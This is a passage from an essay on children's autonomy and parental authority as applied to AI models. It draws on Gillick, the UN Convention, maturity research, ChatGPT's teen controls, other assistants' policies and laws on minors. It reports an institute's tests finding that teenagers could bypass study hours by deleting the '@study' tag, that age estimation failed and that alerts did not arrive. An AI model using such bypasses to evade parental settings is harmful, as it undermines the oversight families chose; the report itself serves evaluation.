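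So a father who wants to guide his daughter's religion and a daughter who wants to read about other religions can both cite the Convention. The drafters left governments to decide how far each claim extends, and some governments didn't accept even that arrangement. Bangladesh, for instance, ratified the Convention with a reservation about a child's freedom of religion.

In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child published General Comment 25, on children's rights online. The committee says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities. Filters should block harmful material without cutting children off from other information, and children shouldn't need a parent's consent to use online counselling services. The committee also wants governments to stop companies from using automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. A literal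 reading might rule out an assistant that encourages a boy to finish his homework, so the committee presumably meant manipulation.

A general comment is guidance and doesn't bind courts. The Convention itself imposes duties on governments, not companies. The United States, where the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are based, signed it in 1995 but is the only UN member that hasn't ratified it. A developer that wants one policy for the whole world still has a reason to take the Convention seriously, because nearly every country has accepted its basic idea that a child's say should grow with her abilities.

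### Gillick and the child who understands

In England, the House of Lords had to turn that idea into a rule in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). In 1980 the health department had told doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, who had four daughters under 16, wrote to her health authority forbidding its staff to prescribe it to them without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgement. She sued and lost, then won in the Court of Appeal.

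The House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to say that a fifteen-year-old couldn't validly agree to have a broken arm set. Like Locke, he held that parents have their authority for the child's benefit. He also adopted an earlier judge's description of parental control as a "dwindling right", which "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

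Lord Scarman set out the test now called Gillick competence. Under it, a parent's right to decide about treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what the doctor proposes. He set a high standard for contraception. A girl had to understand the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, and the emotional effects of pregnancy or abortion, as well as how the pill works.

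People often confuse Lord Fraser's conditions with Gillick competence. He said a doctor could give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' consent if she understood his advice, he couldn't persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them, she was very likely to have sex anyway, her health would probably suffer without his help, and her best interests required it. Only the first condition concerns her capacity. The others protect her welfare, so a doctor following Lord Fraser could turn away a girl who fully understood the advice.

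In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Parker had preferred a fixed age because he thought it impracticable to assess each child on each question. Lord Scarman replied that growing up is continuous and that a fixed line would be artificial. He pointed out that the law had long used different ages for different purposes. In the eighteenth century a boy could take the oath of allegiance at 12, agree to marry at 14 and act as an executor at 18, but he did not come of age until 21. Lord Templeman, who dissented, accepted that an intelligent fifteen-year-old could agree to have her tonsils out, but denied that she could decide to start having sex. He disagreed with the majority mainly about how difficult this particular decision was, and less about whether capacity depends on the decision.

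Lord Scarman admitted that his test would create uncertainty and give doctors a lot of power. He accepted this because doctors have long training and a strict code, and can lose their careers if they abuse their position. The British government later said it regarded *Gillick* as a general principle that applies beyond contraception and abortion (Hansard, 2002). But applying the principle still requires a trained person who meets the child and is accountable for the result.

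### When a child says no

English courts have been much less willing to let a child refuse treatment than to let her accept it. In *Re R* (1991) and *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal considered a fifteen-year-old who refused antipsychotic drugs and a sixteen-year-old with anorexia who didn't want to move to a specialist unit. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued, which the doctor can get from any one of a competent child, a parent or a court. A competent child can therefore consent to treatment on her own, but if she refuses, a parent or court can still consent for her. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2021 that judges could still authorise transfusions for two Jehovah's Witnesses, aged 16 and 17, who had refused blood.

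Critics find it illogical to let children accept treatment but not refuse it, since anyone who understands a treatment well enough to accept it presumably understands it well enough to refuse. The courts seem to be responding to risk. Doctors offer only treatment they expect to help, so accepting it is usually the safer choice, while refusing a blood transfusion may be fatal. If risk is the reason, the distinction between accepting and refusing is a rough substitute for weighing the risk itself, because a child can also accept something dangerous or refuse something trivial.

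In *Re E* (1990) a judge ordered transfusions for a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness who had leukaemia. The judge found the boy intelligent but thought he didn't grasp how distressing his death would be. At eighteen the boy refused further transfusions and died. His refusal at fifteen had not been a phase, but the judge could not have known that, and a mistaken decision to let him refuse could not have been reversed.

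In the United States, some states have a mature-minor doctrine, which lets sufficiently mature minors consent to medical treatment. In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), a seventeen-year-old girl saw an osteopath about her back without telling her parents. Tennessee's Supreme Court held that she could consent, and adopted an old "rule of sevens", under which children under seven have no capacity, those from seven to fourteen are presumed to lack it, and those over fourteen are presumed to have it. Evidence about a particular child can overturn either presumption. Illinois went further in *In re E.G.* (1989), which accepted that a mature seventeen-year-old might refuse even a life-saving transfusion, but other states have not followed.

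In *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), the main opinion of the US Supreme Court held that a state requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion must also let her ask a judge for permission without telling her parents. The judge had to grant it if she was mature and well informed enough to decide for herself or, failing that, if an abortion would be in her best interests. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so states no longer have to offer this procedure, known as judicial bypass, though some still do.

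Minnesota's experience suggests that judges found maturity hard to assess. Between 1981 and 1986, girls there filed 3,573 petitions, and the courts granted all but 15. Perhaps nearly every girl who went to court was mature or met the best-interests test, but judges may also have been unable to assess a stranger's maturity in a few minutes. An assistant, which can't see the girl's face, would have the same trouble.

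### A minor's right to hear

Asking a question is different from having an operation, and American law gives minors considerable freedom to receive speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no general power to restrict the ideas they encounter. He noted that Grimm's fairy tales are also gory. California claimed the law helped parents, but Scalia answered that not every parent objected to the games, so the law enforced what the state thought parents ought to want.

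Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, surveyed child-rearing in early America and concluded that the people who wrote the First Amendment expected parents to control what their children read and whom they met. He concluded that freedom of speech, as they understood it, therefore included no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Scalia answered that, under that reading, a state could make it a crime to let a seventeen-year-old into a political rally or a church without a parent's permission.

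Thomas may be right about eighteenth-century fathers, but his view has odd results as a guide to what children are owed today. It would let a state require a parent's permission before a teenager could hear a sermon that might strengthen her faith. The Court does allow some limits, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages. None of this obliges a developer to answer Nadia, but it undermines the claim that a minor's question about religion is improper just because she asked it without her parents' approval.

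### What tests of maturity have found

If children's say should grow with their abilities, it helps to know when those abilities develop. In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. They measured psychosocial maturity, which is roughly self-restraint, by whether people resisted their friends' influence, waited for a larger reward, learned to avoid losing bets and paused before starting a puzzle.

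Icenogle and her colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising in the twenties. They call this difference a maturity gap and suggest one legal age, perhaps 16, for decisions people can make calmly and another, 18 or older, for decisions they make when rushed, angry or influenced by others.

Self-restraint did not follow the average pattern in every country. It showed no significant change with age in Jordan and Kenya, and in Colombia it fell again after the mid-twenties. Across the whole sample, age accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many sixteen-year-olds must have shown more restraint than many adults. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't fully separate the effects of age from those of birth year.

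Researchers have since questioned the age of 16. In 2023 Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and his colleagues combined four sets of data on more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35. They found that executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do, improved quickly until about 15 and then slowly until 18 to 20. Children also develop at very different speeds. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* reports that among adolescents of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory, while verbal ability depended on age itself. A girl's speech can therefore seem more or less mature than her reasoning.

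Repeating digits is a very different task from deciding whether to believe in God. Two other studies tested decisions directly, though both were about medicine. In 1982 Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave hypothetical medical dilemmas to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The fourteen-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less but mostly preferred the same sensible options. In 2014 Irma Hein and her colleagues assessed 161 young patients whom doctors had invited to join real medical research. Those over about 11 were generally competent to decide whether to take part, while those under about nine and a half generally were not. In both studies the participants made calm choices with an adult explaining, which is when teenagers decide best.

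### A test for each decision

These cases and findings suggest that who decides should depend on the decision as well as the child. *Gillick* makes the child's understanding central. The cases about refusal add how much harm a wrong choice could do and whether it could be reversed, and the research on maturity adds the pressure of the moment. A child should have the final say when she understands the choice well enough, given the possible harm and how hard it would be to undo, and when nothing about the situation is likely to overwhelm her judgement. Otherwise her parents should decide, after listening to her.

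A nine-year-old can choose her own haircut under this test, since hair grows back. A fifteen-year-old may understand what it means to post an angry video about her teacher, but she is in a poor position to decide at midnight with two friends urging her on. She may also never be able to delete every copy. The same girl could sensibly choose her exam subjects if she had a fortnight to think about them.

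The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar sliding scale for medical patients in *Deciding for Others* (1989). One objection is that adults who dislike a child's choice can overrule it by calling the stakes high and finding that she doesn't understand. To guard against this, whoever applies the test should also consider the harm of overruling her, and set the standard before hearing which option she prefers.

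Religion makes it especially hard to agree on the stakes, because some parents think a daughter who stops going to religious classes is risking her soul. As with emergencies, an assistant should count only harms that people with very different outlooks recognise. Devout parents may fairly object that this leaves out what matters most, and the assistant shouldn't pretend otherwise.

The test of understanding applies to decisions, and children usually ask for information before they decide. A doctor explains an operation first and then checks whether the patient has understood. An assistant would reverse that order if it refused to explain a subject until a child showed that she understood it. Some information, such as how to make a weapon, is dangerous in itself, but information about what Hindus or atheists believe is not. A child's age should mostly affect how the assistant explains those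 beliefs.

### What a chat can show

An assistant can see some of what the test requires and has to guess the rest.

| What matters | What a chat may show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether the child can explain the choice and its drawbacks, and cope with a follow-up question | Whether the words are her own |
| Stakes | What usually happens to people who make this choice | How her own family would react |
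| Reversibility | Whether people can normally undo it | Whether her school or parents would take her back |
| Pressure | A deadline, obvious distress, a friend she mentions | Who is sitting next to her, or what happened an hour ago |

Fluent writing is a poor sign that a child understands the decision she wants to make. An eleven-year-old can paste in mature-sounding reasons that another chatbot wrote. An assistant can check better by asking how she thinks her parents would reply, or what she would miss if she got her way, because those answers depend on her own life. Too many such questions would make the conversation feel like an exam and drive teenagers away.

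An assistant also lacks what made Lord Scarman willing to trust doctors. No professional body can strike it off, and it will rarely learn how things turned out, so it shouldn't certify anyone as competent. It can choose how much help to give a child based on what would happen if it had misjudged her. A child who asks about the history of Buddhism gets a dull answer if the assistant overestimates her. But one who wants to stop taking her epilepsy medicine could die, so the assistant should urge her to talk to her doctor and her parents first, however well she argues.

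### Nadia's doubts at nine, thirteen and sixteen

Nadia is fifteen in the DOUBT case, and the right responses to her question about the religion and her request about the classes depend on her age. Since 1921, German law has given children more say over their religion as they get older. If a court has to settle a dispute about a child's religious upbringing, it must hear the child once she is ten. From twelve, she can refuse to be moved to a different religion, and from fourteen she can choose her own. Lord Scarman disliked the artificiality of fixed ages, but a family can look them up.

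At nine, Nadia can understand that her parents believe their religion is true, that other people disagree, and that people have argued about it for thousands of years. The assistant should tell her so and answer her next question just as honestly. It would do better to ask what made her wonder than to volunteer a list of objections to miracles, because she may have lost a grandfather or heard from a classmate that her family is going to hell. Her parents should decide whether she attends classes, since another term will do her little lasting harm and she probably can't yet judge what she would miss. The assistant can still help her tell them what she dislikes, because they would want to know if, for example, the teacher frightens her.

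If Nadia were thirteen, she could follow a full account of why believers believe and why others doubt, including what her parents' own tradition teaches about doubt. The main worry at this age is pressure. She may be typing straight after a row, so the assistant could ask whether something happened today and suggest that she sleep on it before announcing anything. It can help her write her case for stopping the classes and point out what her parents are likely to answer. Arguing her case takes less maturity than making the decision herself, because her parents still have to be persuaded. She might propose finishing the year first or trying a different teacher.

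At sixteen she should get the same answer about the religion that an adult would get. She probably understands the choice about the classes, she has time to think, and most congregations would gladly have her back. That gives her a strong claim to decide, and the assistant can tell her so if she asks. It can't excuse her from anything, and her parents may still insist, so it can be most useful by helping her make her case honestly and well. Its advice should be more cautious if the classes belong to a religious school that would expel her for dropping them, or if her father has threatened to put her out of the house. Either would make dropping the classes much harder to undo, and the assistant may not find out unless it asks.

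## What minors' accounts let parents and teenagers decide today

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT users mainly by age because it can't assess each of its billion weekly users individually, the way an English doctor has to judge whether a particular girl understands a particular treatment. It applies special rules to minors' accounts, which are those whose holders it knows or estimates to be under 18. If a parent connects their own account to a minor's account, the minor's account becomes a linked account, and the parent can change some settings and receive alerts.

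### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. Because children can lie about their age, OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages as well as ask for them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the system bases its estimate on how old the account is, when and how the user is active, what they talk about and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as under 18 and lets adults prove their age.

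Age prediction can err in both directions. A thirty-year-old teacher who asks about algebra homework every evening might be classified as a minor, and would have to verify her age to get the adult version back. If a fourteen-year-old registers as an adult and the system classifies her as one, she doesn't get the teenage protections, and her parents may not know she lacks them.

### The Under-18 Principles

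In December 2025, OpenAI added four commitments, called the Under-18 Principles, to its Model Spec. The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should encourage offline relationships and point teenagers to people and services they can trust. It should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should also be open about what they can expect.

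None of the four commitments requires the model to obey parents. Under the commitment to offline support, the model could direct a worried girl to her mother, or equally to a teacher or an aunt. If she is worried about losing her faith, those conversations may be very different. The commitment to treat teenagers as teenagers is closest to the idea of evolving capacities, though it covers everyone from 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and its chief executive, Arthur Evans, called for more protection for younger users. He also wanted young people's use of AI to be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults", which is more supervision than OpenAI's controls allow.

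When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it described stricter rules about teenagers' relationships with the assistant. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks. These rules prohibit the assistant from playing Nadia's boyfriend, but they don't cover what view it should take of her having a boyfriend.

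### Who can change which setting

Either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the other has to accept. The table is based on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026.

| Decision | Linked parent | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the link | Can do so at any time | Can do so at any time, but the parent gets a notice |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Sets them | Can see the setting but not change it |
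| Study mode in new chats | Can make it the default, always or at set hours | Can still use ChatGPT |
| Extra filter for sensitive content | May be able to turn it off | Can't turn it off |
| Voice, images, saved memories, web access for ChatGPT's agent | Can turn each of them off | Can use whatever is on |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | Can turn it off | Can't change the parent's choice |
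| Health feature | Can remove it | Chooses which health data to connect |
| Reading the teenager's chats | Can't | Can |

Most features are on by default, but study mode and quiet hours are off. A mother who only links the accounts will get alerts but won't limit her daughter's time. OpenAI may also use the daughter's chats to improve its models unless the mother turns that setting off. This default benefits the company, and a parent who never opens the menu won't know she can change it.

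Parents can loosen some protections as well as tighten them. The sensitive-content filter reduces graphic material, viral challenges, "extreme beauty ideals", and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. A parent who finds it too strict may be able to turn it off, though the other protections for teenagers remain.

A teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If Nadia's parents were divorced and disagreed about quiet hours, the linked parent would set them. American and English courts have long settled disputes between separated parents, but OpenAI leaves this decision to the family, and in practice to whichever parent Nadia accepts.

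The right to end the link is the most important thing a teenager controls, and it is the same at 13 as at 17. It makes parental control on ChatGPT partly a matter of consent. Nadia can end her mother's quiet hours in a few seconds by unlinking, but her mother will be notified and can take away her phone. So the settings work best in families that have already agreed on them. In other families, the notice mostly means that parents and children argue in person instead of through the app.

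### What parents see

Linking accounts does not let a parent read a teenager's chats, live or afterward. OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript either, even after an alert.

A safety alert is a message to a parent when the system detects signs of serious danger. OpenAI lists a few situations in which it may send one:

- Trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm.
- Reviewers find behaviour that may point to an eating disorder.
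- OpenAI permanently closes the account over conversations about acts of violence.
- ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends the account, over a serious concern about violence or harm to others. OpenAI was still introducing these alerts in late November.

The alert briefly describes the type of concern, suggests where to find help, and can mention what has happened to the account. When OpenAI added alerts about violence in July 2026, it updated its announcement of parental controls (2025) to say that these alerts were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger or abstract questions.

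Nothing on the list concerns religion, dating, politics or cheating. In the DOUBT and SECRET cases, Nadia's parents would get no alert, even if they felt strongly that they should. Whether or not the alerts work, OpenAI has drawn the line between emergencies and value conflicts roughly where people of different outlooks could accept it.

### What happens at 18

Parental controls end once ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then tells both the parent and the account holder, removes the link between their accounts, and ends the alerts and teenage protections. Other settings stay as they were, so a feature that a parent turned off when the account holder was 14 may still be off until the account holder changes it.

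A parent can invite an adult son or daughter to link accounts again, but the invitation has no effect unless they accept. Adults can also choose a Trusted Contact, one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A teenager's alerts go to the linked parent instead.

In principle, a teenager has the same settings from thirteen until she turns eighteen, when she gets an adult's. Lord Scarman would have found this cutoff artificial. A parent can make the change more gradual by relaxing the settings each year, as Article 5 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child would suggest, but OpenAI's controls don't do this automatically.

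### Where the chain of command leaves parents

A parent can also tell an assistant what to do. The instruction's authority depends on the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which ranks OpenAI above business customers and both above users. The Model Spec also lets some of OpenAI's rules vary with a user's age, and it gives no authority to text that someone quotes or pastes into a chat.

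Parents have no special authority over the assistant, so the weight of a father's instruction depends on how it reaches the assistant. On his own account he is the user, so the assistant can follow his wishes in the LESSON case. If he types "teach only our religion" on his teenage son's account, the assistant will take it as the user's instruction. But his son can cancel it in the next message, because a user's later instructions override earlier ones. If the son instead pastes in a text from his father, the assistant can treat it as information about the family but doesn't have to obey it.

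A parent's setting is much harder for a child to undo from inside the chat. If Nadia's mother has set quiet hours, Nadia can't argue ChatGPT out of them. However, her mother has this power only because OpenAI offers it, and only over the settings OpenAI provides.

OpenAI gives business customers a lot of freedom over what they build. A company that makes a Catholic tutor on an OpenAI model can give it a Catholic outlook for every pupil, but a Catholic mother can't do the same for her daughter's ChatGPT. This difference seems odd if parental authority is the reason for shaping a child's lessons, but it makes more sense if the reason is that people who open a Catholic tutor know what they are getting.

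OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes much the same division of roles between OpenAI, business customers and users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The revision therefore doesn't seem to have given parents a separate role.

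OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. It describes new guidance on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. If Nadia has mentioned that she hates upsetting her grandmother, the assistant could fairly bring that up when she plans to announce her doubts at a family dinner. It would be drawing on Nadia's values, and would consider her parents' values only because she cares about them.

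The new text also covers choices people might regret. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to help users reconsider, for instance before they send an angry email, without treating its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This rule limits how the assistant can use Feinberg's argument about the adult a child will become. The assistant may ask Nadia whether she might one day miss her religious classes, but it shouldn't act as though Nadia at thirty had already said she does.

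### How well the protections work

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts and published the results in October 2026. It ran its full set of teenage tests in July and early August. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, it checked that its test accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. Comparing the two rounds shows what changed for a teenager over the summer, but it can't show that the new features caused every change, since OpenAI may have altered ChatGPT in other ways during those weeks.

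The most worrying result for parents was that no alert arrived when testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Alternatively, human reviewers may hesitate when they have only one conversation to go on. Either way, a parent who has just linked accounts can't count on an alert if their child writes something alarming.

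ChatGPT also failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The institute treats five severe harms as red lines and expects an assistant to respond properly to each at least 95 per cent of the time. After the launch, ChatGPT fell short of that standard on three of them. It reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person.

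Age estimation worked no better. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Teenagers could easily get around study hours by deleting the "@study" tag at the start of a message or choosing an option to see the answer. A mother who sets study hours therefore makes it slightly harder for her daughter to get a finished answer, which may be enough if her daughter partly agrees with her.

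The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it for now. In KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*, its director, Tom Siegel, recommends that teenagers not use it. The institute takes money from philanthropists and the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says that it alone controls its findings. Industry money would more likely make the verdict lenient than harsh. But Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, and the rating depends on what the institute chose to test and how strict a standard it set. The failures it found are more informative than the rating because OpenAI could repeat the tests.

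OpenAI tells parents that its alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not catch everything. It has also measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, and found rates of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures don't show separately how well the models follow the rules for teenagers, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

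OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) argues that keeping young people safe should not fall mainly on parents or on young people themselves. The principle is sensible for a product few parents understand, but it also means that parents face the consequences when the company's safeguards fail, particularly if they believed they could worry less because they had a linked account.

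### Other assistants

The companies behind other assistants have divided these decisions differently. The table describes what they had announced by early 2026, but they often revise these arrangements.

| Assistant | Minimum age | Who opens the account | What parents control | What parents see | Can anyone set a moral or religious outlook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, for supervised children | Under 13 allowed with a parent's permission | A parent, through Google's Family Link | Whether the child can use it | A notice when the child first uses it | No setting for parents |
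| Meta AI | 13 | The teenager | Time on the app, and access to AI characters | Broad topics of chats, not transcripts | No setting for parents |
| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU, but 18 for open-ended chat | The teenager | Very little | A weekly summary of time spent and characters used, if the teenager agrees | People who create characters can, for adult users |
| Microsoft Copilot | 13, higher in some countries | The teenager, or a parent within a family group | Screen time and blocking, through Microsoft Family Safety | Time spent and sites visited, not chats | No setting for parents |
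| Claude | 18 | The adult user | Nothing | Nothing | Users and business customers can ask for one, within Anthropic's rules |

Meta announced its controls over AI characters and its topic summaries in October 2025. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. The topic summaries give parents information that OpenAI withholds. Depending on how broad the topics are, a mother might learn that her son had been discussing religion without learning what he said. If his family would be alarmed that he had asked at all, the summary could be nearly as revealing as the chat.

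In November 2025, after lawsuits from families whose children had died or been harmed, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the invented characters on its platform. Teenagers could no longer choose to have these conversations, and parents who thought their child was ready couldn't give permission.

Anthropic also excludes minors from its own Claude app but expects some to use Claude anyway, for instance through other companies' products. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, without jumping to conclusions from weak evidence. This leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's estimated ages and fixed settings do. Parents also have no settings to adjust, because Anthropic doesn't offer accounts for children.

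Of these assistants, only supervised Gemini would give the eight-year-old in the LESSON case his own account, which his father could switch on or off. To get lessons in the family's religion, the father would still have to ask for them in a prompt, on his own account or his son's.

### What the law divides between parent and child

Many products set their minimum age at 13 because of the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The parent can also ask to see what the company has collected and have it deleted. Rule changes that companies had to comply with by April 2026 generally let parents refuse to have that information shared with others. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, has said that sharing it to train AI needs separate consent.

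Parents lose their federal right to see what a company has collected about their child when the child turns 13. A mother may be entitled to ask for her twelve-year-old's chats, because they can contain personal information about him. If he moves to a linked ChatGPT account after turning 13, she can't see his chats at all. The law protects privacy, and Congress did not choose 13 as the age when children can judge a religion. Even so, 13 has become the age at which most companies start dealing with a child directly.

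California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly imposes duties on companies. They must have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also make clear that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, which may well include general-purpose assistants. It gives parents no settings and no right to an alert, so a fifteen-year-old gets the break reminders whether or not her parents want them.

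Some states have instead passed laws that require app stores to check ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah passed the first in March 2025, with its main requirements due to take effect in May 2026, and Texas followed. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was to take effect. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age and ask a parent before letting a teenager buy a book. Texas appealed.

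This kind of consent rule lets a parent decide whether a child can install ChatGPT, but doesn't affect what it tells her afterwards. It also does little about the website, which works in any browser. Its main effect may be to make parents aware of the app, which would help the many who don't know their teenagers use chatbots.

Australia has gone further and taken one decision away from families. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, even with a parent's permission. The ban does not cover stand-alone assistants, so an Australian fifteen-year-old may be able to ask ChatGPT about her faith but not discuss it with her cousins on Instagram. Since March 2026, separate industry codes have required age checks where an AI chatbot could give children sexual or other harmful material.

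In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of her data, and lets each country lower it to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Sweden 13. Below that age a parent has to consent, though the regulation's preamble makes an exception for counselling services offered directly to children. The rule applies only if a company relies on consent as its legal basis, and companies often rely on another. When a company does rely on consent, a German fifteen-year-old needs a parent's agreement before an app can process her data, even though she may already choose her own religion.

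Other EU rules bind companies without giving families a say. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy and safety. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with parents able to consent from 13. OpenAI's proposals for European lawmakers would make much of what it already does a legal requirement, including estimating users' ages in ways that protect privacy and adopting policies for users under 18.

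### Time, exposure and values

Parents who use these systems have a fair amount of control over when their child can use an assistant. They can shut ChatGPT off at night or keep a young child off Gemini. They also have some control over what their child is exposed to, though mostly by switching whole features or categories on and off. They have almost no way to decide which values shape the answers their child gets.

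In the ESSAY case, Nadia's mother could make new chats start in study mode, which would fit her view of learning fairly well, but she couldn't block only the assistant's help with drafts. No setting addresses the DOUBT case. Her parents could block ChatGPT entirely, but then she couldn't use it for algebra help or ask it about God. In the SECRET case, they could set quiet hours and still not learn why she was so keen to change them.

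Parental controls are for teenagers, so these arrangements don't cover the grandmother. Nadia's aunt may know the password and be able to type instructions into the account, but OpenAI gives her no official power over what a 79-year-old hears about her church. If the grandmother chose her as a Trusted Contact, the aunt might hear about a risk of suicide but would not hear about donations.

Even though parents get no settings for values, the product isn't neutral, because OpenAI has to decide what teenagers need protection from. Its list includes romantic roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, and many parents would agree with both choices. But a father who also worries about consumerism or casual contempt for religion can't add them. One who agrees with the limits on beauty ideals but finds those on violent stories too strict may be able to turn off the whole filter, but not just the limits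 on violence.

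## What a child may keep from parents, and when the assistant should tell

OpenAI's controls already let Nadia keep some things from her parents, who can't read her chats and get an alert only if the system detects signs of a few serious dangers. But in the SECRET case, she also wants the assistant to make sure her parents don't find out. A good reason for not telling them may not justify helping her hide things from them.

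### Privacy, confidentiality, secrecy and deception

Nadia has privacy if her parents don't look at her chats, and confidentiality if the assistant doesn't tell them what she wrote. Secrecy goes further, because the assistant helps her hide something, for instance by inventing a study group to explain her Thursday afternoons. In deception, the assistant itself lies to a parent.

Leaving a child's chats unread, keeping her secrets, helping her hide something and lying for her each need their own justification. Nadia's mother may leave the chats unread because a girl needs somewhere to think out loud. That is a good reason not to browse, but it doesn't rule out an alert about suicide. A doctor keeps a girl's confidence so that she will come back, but this doesn't justify writing a false note for her parents, because she will come back without one. A girl planning to leave a violent home may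 need help hiding a packed bag. Even then, the assistant would rarely have to lie to her father, since it could refuse to discuss her with him.

Deception also damages trust in a way that silence doesn't. Nadia's mother uses the same assistant for her own questions, and she couldn't rely on its answers if it would lie to her whenever her daughter had a good enough reason. Nadia couldn't rely on it either, since her mother might one day have a good reason for it to lie to Nadia.

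### The case for telling parents

Parents are responsible for their children and can't act on what they don't know. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the California schools case, one couple learned that their daughter was living as a boy only after she attempted suicide. They had been to parent-teacher meetings before then, and nobody mentioned it. Telling them might not have prevented the attempt, but they could have looked for help sooner.

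This responsibility gives parents a claim to the information they need to look after a child, but not to everything they would like to know. For example, a father needs to know that his son has stopped eating, but he can look after the boy well without knowing which girl his son likes.

Parents also know things that a chat leaves out. A mother may recognise an alarming sentence as a song lyric, or know that her son stopped taking his antidepressants last week. She can't use that knowledge unless somebody tells her about the chat. But parents miss things too, and sometimes the chat leaves out the fact that a parent is a danger to the child.

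Danger is also hard to judge from text, so telling parents whenever there is doubt can produce many false alerts. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use an assistant in a week and 100 of them are in serious danger. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. These figures are invented, but detectors of rare dangers often produce more false alerts than correct ones. Human reviewers can remove some of the false alerts. The rest may be worth accepting for suicide, because a false alert usually leads to an awkward conversation, while a missed case can mean a death. They are much harder to accept if the alert reveals a girl's doubts about God.

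### The case against telling them

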